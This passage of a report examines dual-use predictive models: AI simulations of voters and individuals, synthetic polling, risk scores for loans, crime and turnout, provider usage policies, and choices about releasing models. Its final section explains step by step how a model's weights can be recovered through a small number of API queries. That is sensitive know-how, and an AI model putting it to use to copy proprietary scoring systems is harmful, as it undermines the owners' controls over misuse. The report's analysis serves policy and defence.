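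Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. The model received a person's session so far and gave a probability to each possible next choice. Its error was the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the choice the person actually made. Centaur's error was 0.44, against 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. This means that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, against 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also beat Llama on kinds of experiment missing from its training data, including logic problems.

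These averages can't show whether Centaur predicts some groups better than others. Its developers acknowledge that the data contain little about differences between individuals and heavily overrepresent educated people in rich Western countries.

Predicting someone's next choice is also easier than simulating their behaviour. Suppose a person plays the first slot machine 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and plays the second one 45 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right 98 times out of 99. If the same model simulated the whole game, starting on the first machine, it would never switch.

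Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on both predicting choices and playing alone in a game of this kind, where the better machine changed halfway through. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but when it played alone, it reacted only weakly to the change and in some runs never switched. The comparison data came from a standard model of learning, not from people, which weakens the test. But Centaur also diverged from human data in a second game, which had been part of its training.

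Binz and colleagues had also simulated that second game and found that Centaur behaved similarly to people. They compared total reward and how much the players explored, whereas Namazova and colleagues looked at whether good choices became more common as the game went on, as they do among people.

Language models can also be unreliable when wording changes. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that Centaur and other models did not consistently match people's answers after the researchers reworded a set of moral scenarios, although Centaur did better than two older OpenAI models. A campaign that uses a model to test variations on a slogan needs it to predict how people will respond to each wording.

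Anyone can download Centaur and its training data, and a smaller version runs on free online hardware. A model of slot-machine choices has no obvious use in excluding people, but a lender or police department could use the same method for that purpose by turning its own records into text and fine-tuning an open model on them.

### The simulation of 1,052 interviewed people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated real individuals instead of types of people. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their life story and views on current issues, following a script written by sociologists. To simulate someone, the researchers put that person's whole transcript into a language model's prompt and instructed the model to answer as that person.

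Participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. They repeated everything two weeks later, because people don't answer consistently and a simulation can't be expected to match someone's responses more closely than that person's own repeat responses do.

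The simulations matched the survey answers of the people they simulated 68.85% of the time, while those people repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, which is the source of the widely quoted claim that the simulations were 85% accurate. Simulations that used only age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71 on the same scale.

In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model from Anthropic. For 200 participants, they also checked how often each participant's simulation agreed with one that had no information about that person.

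| Information in the prompt | Agreement with the real person | Agreement with the generic simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 61% | 75% |
| Interview and survey answers | 73% | 64% |

The same people repeated their earlier answers 80% of the time. A simulation built from demographics therefore mostly reproduces the model's default answers, and needs a good deal of personal information to depart from them.

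Park and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups. For political ideology, the gap was 7.9 percentage points with demographics only and 5.2 with interviews and surveys combined. The latter figure matches the gap in how consistently the participants answered. For education, the accuracy gap fell from 6.9 points to 2.7. The 2024 version of the paper reported that interviews also reduced racial gaps, but in the revision the racial gap was 1.8 points larger with interviews alone than with demographics alone.

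The sample also limits what these comparisons can show. Only 2.3% of participants, about 24 people, had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%. That is too few to learn much about a group that campaigns and lenders often leave out.

The simulations were least accurate on the economic games. Their errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, while predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28. Participants repeated their own choices with an error of 0.21. The simulated players chose the highest-earning option too often. Interviews improved predictions of what people say about themselves and the world, but did not measurably improve predictions of what they do with money, which is what a lender would want to know.

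In 2024 Park and colleagues proposed open access to aggregated answers on fixed tasks and a review before anyone could access individual answers on open-ended tasks. The terms are now stricter. Aggregate results and code are public, but researchers must apply even for de-identified individual answers on the fixed tasks. Stanford has not released the interviews or the simulations built from them, and the participants consented only to academic research. Park told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that a simulation of someone should belong to that person, much like their genetic data.

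These terms protect the 1,052 participants but don't prevent anyone from doing the same with other people, because the code is public and the interviews are cheap. Participants received $60 each, about $63,000 in total. Discarding 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so interviews of under half an hour might be enough. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour.

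### Simulated voters in real elections

Political campaigns already pay for simulated voters. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that Republican campaigns use the start-up Aaru to poll simulated voters and predict how voters will respond to ads, and that they also use a platform called MiroFish. Campaigns are drawn to these tools because they are fast and cheap. The Express Tribune reported that one California campaign relied mainly on Aaru for its polling in 2024. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) discusses another product, simulated focus groups.

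Aaru's early method used census data to create a set of simulated voters resembling a district's population, according to Semafor's *No people, no problem*. Its more recent simulations use more personal data. Roytburg (2026) reports in *A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients* that, for New York City's mayoral primary, Aaru simulated every voter using data such as credit card purchases, food-delivery orders and demographic records.

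Aaru's results are mixed. In 2024 it came within 371 votes of the result in a Democratic primary in New York. Mendoza (2024) reported in *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* that in November Aaru wrongly predicted that Kamala Harris would win the presidency, and that most of its other predictions were wrong too. The primary forecast is poor evidence of skill, because a company that makes many forecasts can get one very close by chance.

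The 2026 midterms allowed a fairer test, since no model could have learned the results in training. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared forecasts for 14 races. Synthetic polls had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties. Averages of ordinary polls also did badly, with an error of 6.4 points. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the outcome, and 14 races are too few to settle which method is more accurate.

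Synthetic polls seem to do best on questions that pollsters ask constantly. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, also for Verasight, Morris, Leff and Enns found that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating but was up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. In a random sample of real people, the same increase would cut the typical sampling error on an evenly split question from about 2.2 points to 0.7. Adding simulated people can only average out random variation, and nearly all of the error here came from the model.

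### Errors that fall on particular groups

An accurate national estimate can hide large errors about smaller groups. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* reports that the company's first test came within four points on common political questions, but errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Simulations were especially unreliable for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults, according to *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a report for the Pew Research Center, which polls real people.

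The models also tend to exaggerate the link between people's identities and their opinions. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested four models on two sets of real survey data and found that all of them greatly overstated how well a person's identity predicts their attitudes. Larger models did so too. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) likewise found that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between groups and make some opinions look nearly universal.

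Suppose that 60% of one neighbourhood and 45% of another support a school tax, but a simulation estimates 85% and 20%. A campaign for the tax that trusted the simulation would drop the second neighbourhood from its contact list, although nearly half the people there support the tax. This would be a bad decision even though the simulation ranked the two neighbourhoods correctly. Campaigns that use the same few language models will probably all leave out the same people, as campaigns with similar turnout scores do.

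### Choosing a message

Simulations seem better at predicting how people react to a message than at measuring opinion. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the actual ones at r = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. GPT-4 was at least as accurate as human forecasters. A later version in *Nature* covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Many of the studies came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have memorised their results.

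Predicted effects can correlate highly with real effects even when they are the wrong size. In the 2026 revision by Park and colleagues, the best simulations exaggerated the effects in five experiments by a median factor of 4.9, yet the correlation was 0.92. Suppose that four messages have the following effects on turnout, and a simulation predicts that each effect is five times its actual size.

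| Message | Actual effect on turnout (points) | Simulated effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4 | +2.0 |
| B | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| C | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| D | −0.3 | −1.5 |

A civic group that wants people to vote would send message A, and an opponent who wants them to stay home would send message D. Both would choose correctly, even though every predicted number is wrong. Both sides can use turnout scores to list people, but, as the first section explained, the scores don't predict how those people would respond to a message. A working message simulator would provide some of that information.

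In one of the five experiments, the real effect was close to zero, but the simulation based on demographics produced a significant positive effect and the one based on survey answers produced a significant negative one. Turnout messages usually have very small effects, and Park and colleagues say their method has not been robustly tested on small effects. The correlation Hewitt and colleagues found pools 70 quite different experiments, so it doesn't show that a model can choose the best of four similar postcards. Survey experiments record what people say after reading something, which may differ from what they do on election day.

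### Reviewing a model that has no stated use

A reviewer can check a turnout score because its supplier has to say what it predicts. Murmuration's score, for example, comes with a named election, a population and a test. A language model has none of these until somebody writes a prompt. A university might approve a simulator for testing vaccination messages, and a month later someone could use the same model to test advertisements for high-cost loans. Nothing about the model would have changed to trigger a second review.

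The system that Morris and colleagues tested was about right on Trump's approval and badly wrong on other topics, so no single figure describes its accuracy. Someone has to test each combination of question and group against real people's answers, even though people buy simulations mainly to avoid collecting those answers.

Restricting data also does less to limit simulators, which can imitate a district from public census tables even if an election office refuses to hand over its voter file. The user still needs a list of names to contact anyone, so rules on voter files and credit reports continue to matter at that step. They matter less as simulations draw on purchases and other personal records, since a simulated voter built from one person's data is close to a score for that person. Voters have no right against a campaign comparable to borrowers' right to see and dispute what a credit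 bureau holds about them.

The model's provider is therefore often best placed to notice a harmful use. It can set conditions for its customers and see their prompts, unless it has published the model for anyone to run.

### Providers' usage policies

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 banned political campaigning, election interference and "demobilization activities". They also banned automating high-stakes decisions in credit and policing without human review, and predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on personal traits or profiling. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 banned voter targeting but allowed use in loan approvals if a qualified person reviewed the output. The policy for Llama 3.1, the model Centaur was built from, forbids unlawful discrimination in credit but has no specific rule on campaigning or crime prediction. Providers revise these policies often.

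The wording could allow much of what the earlier sections described. Approval by a bank employee who simply follows the score counts as human review, and in the SCHUFA case banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. Chicago's list used arrest records, so its developers could have argued that it did not rest *solely* on profiling. The ban on campaigning is broader and would cover a party's vote reminders as well as its attempts to discourage people from voting.

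There is little evidence of enforcement. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended the developer of a public chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a Democratic presidential candidate, on behalf of a group supporting him. Journalists had already written about the chatbot. In 2026 researchers tested AI companies' safeguards before the midterms, and several chatbots produced realistic pictures of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox, according to an Atlantic article quoted in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026). The test concerned fake images, so it is only indirect evidence about targeting, credit or policing.

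Simulated voters are probably harder to police than fake pictures. A prompt that asks how a 45-year-old woman in Wisconsin would react to four messages contains nothing forbidden, and a civic group could send the same text as a campaign trying to lower turnout. Republican campaigns have used Aaru, but whether a provider failed to enforce its rules depends on whose model Aaru runs and on what terms.

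The campaign uses of simulations reported so far are polling, focus groups and ad tests. None is a documented case of someone using a simulation to keep voters at home, refuse loans or choose people for arrest. This offers little reassurance, because a campaign can test a message meant to discourage voting on simulated voters without contacting real ones. The Trump campaign's "Deterrence" category became public only because someone leaked the database, and a simulation may leave only a log of prompts.

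## Deciding whether to build and publish a model

A developer can prevent harmful uses most cheaply before fitting anything, while it is still easy to predict something else or drop the project. The decision can follow five steps:

1. Name the outcome, the people it covers and how far ahead the model will predict.
2. List everyone who could realistically get the model or its scores, including people who would get them from the first user.
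3. Write the opposite use beside each intended use. Beside "remind people to vote" go both "tell them to stay home" and "leave them off the list".
4. Ask who could act on the score in each case. Acting takes some hold over the people scored, such as their addresses, the power to arrest them or money to lend.
5. Decide whether to build the model as planned, build a different one or stop.

A simulator based on a language model does not predict a single outcome, so a team has to go through the steps for each kind of question it plans to ask. Writing the answers down also lets later reviewers check them. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) propose a series of questions for this purpose, about whether the task is legitimate and whether the data suit it.

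Most useful models have entries for both help and harm at the third step, so the last step needs a way to weigh the two.

### Two questions about each outcome

Cantrell and colleagues at Princeton and Stanford had to make this decision for hundreds of outcomes. They were using a survey that followed children born in large US cities between 1998 and 2000, and wanted to know what they could predict about the families when the children were 15, using data from earlier years. For each outcome, they asked whether they could reasonably foresee a real situation in which predicting it could harm many people, and whether they could foresee one in which it could help many.

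| | Could help many people | Could not help many people |
|---|---|---|
| Could not harm many people | Predict | Predict |
| Could harm many people | Predict by default, after a team discussion | Do not predict by default, after a team discussion |

The questions covered predictions from any dataset, not just this survey, because someone else could copy the idea with better data. The team also considered whether existing rules would limit the harm.

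The team dropped two outcomes, which recorded whether a teenager had ever liked a girl, or a boy, as more than a friend. Models that predict something so close to sexual orientation could do harm, and the team foresaw no benefit. They kept other outcomes with obvious harmful uses, including whether the police had ever stopped the teenager and whether the family had failed to pay its rent in full. Somebody could use a prediction of unpaid rent to offer a grant, so the default allows it.

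Cantrell and colleagues did not intend anyone to use their models on real families, and they present the table as an example rather than as definitive rules. They based their answers on circumstances in the United States in 2022 and expect such judgments to change.

### Three models in the same box

Models of turnout, of who will be shot and of who will default on a loan are all in the same box of the table.

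| | Turnout | Being shot | Loan default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Remind people to vote | Offer paid work and therapy | Lend to people with thin files |
| Opposite use | Discourage people or skip them | Treat them as suspects | Sell them overpriced loans |
| Who could act | Any campaign with the voter file | The police and anyone they share the list with | Lenders that can obtain the scores |
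| Could harm many? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could help many? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Default | Predict, after discussion | Predict, after discussion | Predict, after discussion |

By definition, every dual-use model that affects enough people falls into that category. The table is therefore useful for identifying predictions with no beneficial use, but for the models in this report, its only guidance is that the team should discuss them.

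The word "could" is part of the trouble with the second question, because someone can always imagine a city that offers jobs to people at risk of being shot. If the city that wants the model has no such programme, only the police will act on the scores, so the answer is no and the default becomes not to predict. A team that expects someone to use its model should answer the question for a named place and a programme that already has funding.

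The word "many" is also a problem because a model could seriously affect each person on a short list. Chicago's first list sent to commanders had only 426 names, so a team might have decided that it could not harm many people.

The two questions also leave out how much difference the model would make. Campaigns already predict turnout from past voting, so a university that drops a turnout project protects almost nobody. But a police department without an analyst may not get a shooting model if the university declines to build one. A new model of loan default falls in between, because lenders already have scores for most borrowers and the model would newly sort only those with little credit history.

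### How little the complex models added

The team also has to ask how well the model will work. Cantrell and colleagues had more than 15,000 variables describing each family from the child's birth to age nine. They trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes, chose the best one for each outcome using one part of the data and measured its accuracy on another. Their measure, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone.

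The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The team then compared each chosen model with a regression on a single variable that a computer had picked without expert help. The median gain from the complex procedure was 0.01. Even in the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was only 0.06.

| Outcome when the child was 15 | R² of the chosen model | R² of the one-variable model |
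|---|---|---|
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Child ever suspended or expelled | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Rent or mortgage not paid in full in the past year | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Child ever stopped by police | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Eviction | 0.04 | 0.05 |

These results come from only 2,121 families and predictions six years ahead. Public agencies often have records on far more people and predict only weeks or months ahead, which should help them, although they know less about each person. But the test was easier than real use in one way, because the researchers trained and tested the models on children of the same age in the same years, so the patterns had no time to change. We can also learn little from the results about predicting turnout, which is much easier. They are a good reason to distrust a vendor who reports a complex model's accuracy without comparing it with a simple one.

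### What low accuracy does to the people scored

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tenants will miss their rent next year, and a calibrated score puts 200 of them in a high-risk group and 800 in a low-risk group. For a calibrated score,

R² = variance of the scores / (b(1 − b))

where b is the base rate, here 0.1. With an R² of 0.03, the variance is 0.0027, and the only way to get it with groups of these sizes is for about 20.4% of the high-risk group and 7.4% of the low-risk group to miss their rent.

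| R² | High-risk group: will miss rent | High-risk group: will pay | Low-risk group: will miss rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (200 people picked at random) | 20 | 180 | 80 |
| 0.03 | 41 | 159 | 59 |
| 0.35 | 91 | 109 | 9 |

A charity that offers grants to the high-risk group would reach 41 people in trouble, twice as many as by picking at random. So even a poor score can be useful for helping people if mistakes cost only money. Landlords who used the same score to refuse tenants would turn away 159 people who would have paid their rent and accept 59 who would not. Even if the score had an R² of 0.35, more than half of the people they refused would have paid.

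Low accuracy therefore makes inclusive uses less beneficial and causes exclusionary uses to harm more people by mistake. It doesn't stop landlords from using the score, since they lose little by refusing one applicant when others are waiting.

A simpler model with an R² of 0.02 would find 37 of the 100, compared with 41 for the complex version. As with Chicago's model of shooting victims, keeping the complex version secret would therefore do little to prevent misuse, and publishing it would barely help the charity.

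### The case against scoring individuals

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that developers should usually not build systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They found 47 examples in 387 articles, reports and web pages, and examined eight closely, including tools for bail, hiring, loans and child protection.

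*Against Predictive Optimization* lists seven flaws that it argues a better model can't remove, because they come from the method itself. Several have come up already, such as the gap between predicting an outcome and knowing how to change it. Others appear only when a model is used outside the place where its developers tested it. The Public Safety Assessment, a US bail tool, was built from 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. In some places that adopted it, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in those cases, so the tool's cut-offs led courts to detain too many people.

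Appealing a score also costs money, because someone has to explain the score, check the data and hear the complaint. This work uses up much of the saving that made the tool attractive.

Wang and colleagues also criticise a well-known proposal by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and others to predict which patients will die within a year of a hip or knee replacement, and so benefit little from it. Denying surgery to the riskiest 10% would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone 38,533 for patients who would have lived, so nearly four in five refusals would be wrong. The proposal is less wasteful than this suggests, because lower-risk patients would get those operations instead. But a patient refused surgery because of a wrong prediction has good reason to object. Wang and colleagues say their criticism would be weaker if the model reallocated only the riskiest 1% of operations.

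Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that their tool is not harmful, instead of leaving civil society to prove that it is. They provide 27 questions for this purpose. The conclusion is reasonable for bail, but the evidence for a general rule is weaker than it looks. They checked eight systems for seven flaws, and for 34 of the 56 combinations they had only partial or circumstantial evidence. They attribute this to secretive developers and a lack of research. Their 2023 draft called these systems "presumptively illegitimate", while the abstract published in 2024 makes the narrower claim that the approach fails on its own terms.

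They also ask for more justification when a system imposes burdens, such as detention, than when it offers opportunities, such as a university place. A dual-use score can be used for either, so what has to be justified is the rule for acting on the score, which a developer who sells scores to other organisations often doesn't choose.

*Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2017) objects to the purpose of crime risk scores, whatever their accuracy or bias. From the 1970s, US courts and prisons moved from clinical interviews, which were meant to identify treatment, to statistical tools based on facts such as age and criminal record. Those facts predict reoffending fairly well, but nobody can change them. A judge can use a high score to decide against releasing someone, but not to work out what would make release safer. Detention can also lead to job loss and weaken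 family ties, which makes a new offence more likely and the prediction partly self-fulfilling.

Later tools added facts that can change, such as employment and drug use, although many of these predict less well. Barabas and colleagues want to go further and use machine learning to search for possible causes of crime, which researchers would then test with causal methods. This would be more useful to a probation service than a ranking, but it would not help a judge who has to decide about a defendant before anyone has done the research.

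### Human judgment as the alternative

Supporters of risk scores reply that someone will make the decision anyway. *Punishing Risk* (2018), an article on sentencing, reports their argument that judges already predict who will reoffend and the tools only help them do it better. The evidence on this point is old and unusually consistent.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes a 1928 study in which the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored men who came before the Illinois parole board by counting how many of 21 favourable facts applied to each. Two prison psychiatrists also judged the men but could call some of them uncertain. Among men rated unlikely to violate parole, Burgess's count was right 86% of the time and the psychiatrists 85% and 80%. Among those rated likely to violate it, the count was right 51% of the time and the psychiatrists 30% and 51%.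 Burgess intended this early crime score to make parole more liberal.

Two later reviews pooled many such comparisons between mechanical rules and experts. The first covered 136 predictions, and the rules were clearly better in 46% of them, about equal in 48% and clearly worse in fewer than 6%. The second covered 48, and statistical methods did better in 52% of them and experts in 10%.

Recht thinks the result follows almost by definition from scoring rules and people on their average accuracy. Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical records and 70 of them will repay. A rule that predicts repayment for all of them is right 70 times. A loan officer who sees the same records and predicts repayment for a random 70 of them will be right about 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 times. The officer can beat the rule only by knowing something that isn't in the records. People sometimes have that kind of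 knowledge, but evidently not often enough to raise their average above the rule's.

This argument supports using scores only when there are few possible outcomes, a computer can read the data, and people agree that the average is what matters. Recht also warns that these systems can erode expertise and take over decisions that should be left to discretion. Some tools predict no better than people do. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool with 137 inputs, and a model with two inputs nearly matched COMPAS.

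The reply also assumes that somebody has to decide about each person. A parole board does, and so does a bank considering a loan application. But nobody had to sort millions of voters into advertising audiences in 2016, and no staff could have done it by hand. A police department without a list of names can still investigate the crimes that people report. For models of this kind, the alternative to a score is often no decision about the person.

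Organisations can also replace both scores and judgment with simple public rules. US states gave out the first COVID-19 vaccines by category, such as age group or work in healthcare, instead of ranking individuals by their predicted risk of death. Wang and colleagues point out that people could understand these categories, argue about them and see when their turn was likely to come. Organisations can also use a partial lottery, which picks at random from everyone who meets a minimum standard. When predictions are inaccurate, a lottery does little worse than ranking people by score, and it provides a comparison group for measuring whether the help worked. Wang and colleagues advise against lotteries for decisions such as bail, where equal treatment matters more.

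### Safer versions of the same model

A team that still wants to predict something has three ways to reduce harm before release.

A model can only predict what someone recorded, and the record may measure the wrong thing. ImpactPro, a tool that US health systems use to pick patients for extra care, predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for need. Wang and colleagues note that costs are a poor guide to need when people have unequal access to care. Patients who can't get treatment cost little, so they look healthy and aren't picked for extra care.

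Help that people already receive can also distort the data. One hospital model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to be readmitted, because doctors had been sending them to intensive care. If a hospital had used the model to decide which patients could do without intensive care, it would have denied patients with asthma the care that kept them safe.

It helps to predict an outcome that does not depend on the organisation using the score, as Chicago's later research model did by predicting gunshot injuries instead of arrests. A lender could train on whether customers repaid without soon taking out another loan, which is a better measure of whether the loan helped them than repayment alone. Choosing a better outcome to predict makes the ranking fairer but does not stop anyone from using it for the opposite of its intended purpose, as Chicago's first list showed.

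**Areas instead of persons.** An area forecast names nobody, so it can't put a particular person on an arrest list. It suits help that goes to a whole place, such as a new polling station or clinic, but is less precise for help that goes to individuals. Suppose 100 tenants will miss their rent, 60 in one neighbourhood of 500 people and 40 in another of the same size. Grants to 200 people picked at random from the first neighbourhood would reach 24 of these tenants, compared with 41 for the weak personal score and 20 for a random draw from everyone. Area forecasts also have exclusionary uses. Police can use them to send patrols back to the same streets, and the Texas map-drawers used the low turnout of whole neighbourhoods without scoring individual voters.

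Tutoring can prevent more dropouts if places go to the students it would help most instead of those at highest risk. Wang and colleagues give the example of a student who is likely to drop out because the family is moving to another city. Tutoring won't keep that student in school. Suppose that tutoring lowers the dropout rate from 60% to 58% in a college's highest-risk group and from 30% to 18% in a middle group. Giving 100 tutoring places to the first group would prevent 2 dropouts, and giving them to the second would prevent 12.

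An estimate of benefit is also harder to use against people, because it describes how they respond to one kind of help. A police officer learns little from a list of men who would gain from therapy. The protection is weaker for voter turnout, since the people a reminder would persuade to vote are probably also the ones a discouraging message would keep from voting. An estimate of benefit is also the most expensive of the three, because it requires an experiment with enough people to show who gains. The READI trial in Chicago was large, but it could not detect an effect on its main outcome, so it could not have reliably sorted the men by how much each would gain.

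### Deciding again before publication

Researchers don't always consider misuse at the right time. Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people who work on language technology, and 77% of the 48 who finished said dual use was somewhat or very important to their work. But only 46% thought about it often or always, and the largest group, 31.8%, took no steps to prevent misuse. Another 22.7% chose tasks they thought safer. Those who considered misuse did so mostly while planning a project or writing it up, and less after submitting the paper. The sample is small and mostly academic, but Kaffee and colleagues rightly point out that harms are often easier to see once the model exists.

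A team should therefore repeat the five steps with the finished model. By then the team knows the model's accuracy for each group, how well a simple model would have performed and often who has asked for a copy. It may also find that the helpful programme it was counting on never received funding.

Kaffee and colleagues also report the main objections to holding research back, which are that nobody can reliably predict which results will be harmful and that a ban in one country does not bind researchers in another. Both objections are fair, but they apply more to publishing findings than to publishing a working model. For example, a paper that reports an R² of 0.06 for unpaid rent does not give landlords a tool, and tenants' groups can cite it when they argue against anyone who sells one.

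Publishing evidence that a model fails can also prevent harm. The health technology company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis and claimed that it would rank a patient who developed the condition above one who didn't 76% to 83% of the time. After hundreds of hospitals had adopted it, an outside study published in 2021 found that it did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. After that study and news reports, Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

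## Choosing who gets access, and to what

A team that decides to release a model still has to choose what to share and with whom. It can publish an accuracy figure, sell a list of scores or post the whole training file, and each option lets different people do different things. Most of these choices are hard to reverse, so it helps to compare them before sharing anything.

### Seven forms of release

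| What the developer releases | What the holder can do | What the developer can log | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings only, such as an accuracy figure | Learn what is predictable and how well | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| Aggregate outputs, such as expected turnout by neighbourhood | Choose areas to serve, skip or patrol | Downloads | Nothing, though the figures go out of date |
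| Answers to queries | Score people whose records the holder already has | Every query and who sent it | Future answers |
| Work inside a secure facility | Fit new models to closed records and leave with approved results | Every session and every file that leaves | The account and anything still inside |
| Licensed score lists | Sort and contact everyone on the list | Who received the list | Future updates |
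| Model weights and code | Score anyone, alter the model and pass it on | The first download | Nothing |
| Training data | Predict any outcome in the data | The first handover | Nothing |

The order is only approximate. A researcher in a secure facility can do more than a customer who sends queries, because the researcher can pick a new outcome to predict, but the researcher takes less away.

Score lists become less useful with time, which gives the developer some control over their use. A turnout score for November 2028 is of little use the month after, and the developer can refuse to sell the next one. Until then, the list can spread widely. Chicago's police scores reached other agencies through arrest reports, and nobody tracked who read them.

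Sharing the training data gives the widest access because recipients can predict things the developer chose not to. Cantrell and colleagues declined to model the answers to two questions that came close to revealing a teenager's sexual orientation, but both answers are in the survey's main data file, so any researcher with that file could fit the two models.

### How a few queries give away a model

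Answering queries looks like a safe compromise, since the developer keeps the weights and sees every request. For simple models it gives away almost everything. A logistic regression, the usual method for turnout and credit scores, turns 20 facts about a person into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β + w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀)))

Each x is a fact, each w is the weight on that fact, and β is a constant. There are 21 unknown numbers, and the formula rearranges to

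ln(p / (1 − p)) = β + w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

Every exact probability therefore gives the user one linear equation, and 21 suitable equations determine all 21 unknowns. Suppose the facts are all yes-or-no. The user first asks about an imaginary person for whom every answer is no, and the service returns 0.20, so the intercept β is ln(0.20 / 0.80) = −1.386. The user then changes one answer, "voted in 2022", to yes, and the service returns 0.50. Since ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0, the weight on voting in 2022 must be 1.386. Nineteen similar queries reveal the other weights. The user can then score a whole state on a laptop, and the developer's log will contain only those 21 requests.

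Refusing queries about imaginary people does not make a service much safer. The user can instead pick 21 real voters from the public file whose records differ enough for the equations to be independent, and ask about them by name.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied logistic regressions that they had fitted to public datasets. Copying one took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The number of queries depends on how many inputs the model has, so a model with 21 parameters takes as many queries to copy whether it was trained on ten million loans or a thousand.

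They also attacked commercial services, using models they had trained themselves. They trained a decision tree on German credit records on BigML, a service that let owners charge for predictions, then used a second account to copy it with 1,150 queries. Copying a model hosted by Amazon and trained on census data took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. More complicated models take more queries. A small neural network with 2,225 parameters needed 4,450 before the copy agreed with it 99.9% of the time.

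A developer can make a model harder to copy by returning less detail. If the service answers only "low", "medium" or "high", each reply shows only which range a person falls in, and the user has to search for the point where the answer changes. Halving the gap ten times locates that point to about a thousandth of an input's range. When Tramèr and colleagues reduced the output to yes or no, a near-perfect copy took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with the fuller output, while a copy that agreed with the original on 99% of inputs took 827. With the same 50-fold increase, a near-perfect copy of a model with 20 inputs would take roughly 1,000 queries.

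Reporting predictions in three bands reveals a little more than reporting yes or no. A single cut-off shows where the model divides people but not how steeply the probability climbs on either side. If the developer announces two cut-offs, the user can work out the steepness from the distance between them, and then the exact probabilities. Even if the cut-offs stay secret, the user still recovers the ranking, which is enough to apply an action rule.

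Rounding a model's probabilities protects it less than reporting them in bands. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to their model-extraction attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than one that used labels alone.

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) sorts defences into detecting attacks, preventing them, proving ownership of a copied model, and combinations of these. Detection is difficult when copying takes 21 queries, or even 1,000, because an ordinary campaign might check more voters than that in a morning. Proof of ownership helps a company sue a competitor, but somebody first has to discover the copy, and a campaign that scores voters on its own computer has no reason to reveal it.

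### Whether explanations leak the model

Lenders in the United States and Europe have to explain refusals, and a company might object that explanations help people copy its model. *Cutpurse* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this objection by studying LIME, a common tool that explains a prediction by listing the facts that mattered most and a range for each one, such as income between $20,000 and $35,000.

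An attacker trying to copy a model gained no consistent advantage from knowing which facts mattered most, compared with picking facts at random. Knowing the ranges helped a lot in some cases, raising agreement between the copy and the original by up to 41 percentage points. But LIME's default ranges are the quartiles of a reference dataset, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them without the explanations. On models with continuous inputs, such as income, an attack that used no explanations produced copies that agreed with the original 7 percentage points more often than those from an earlier attack that used them.

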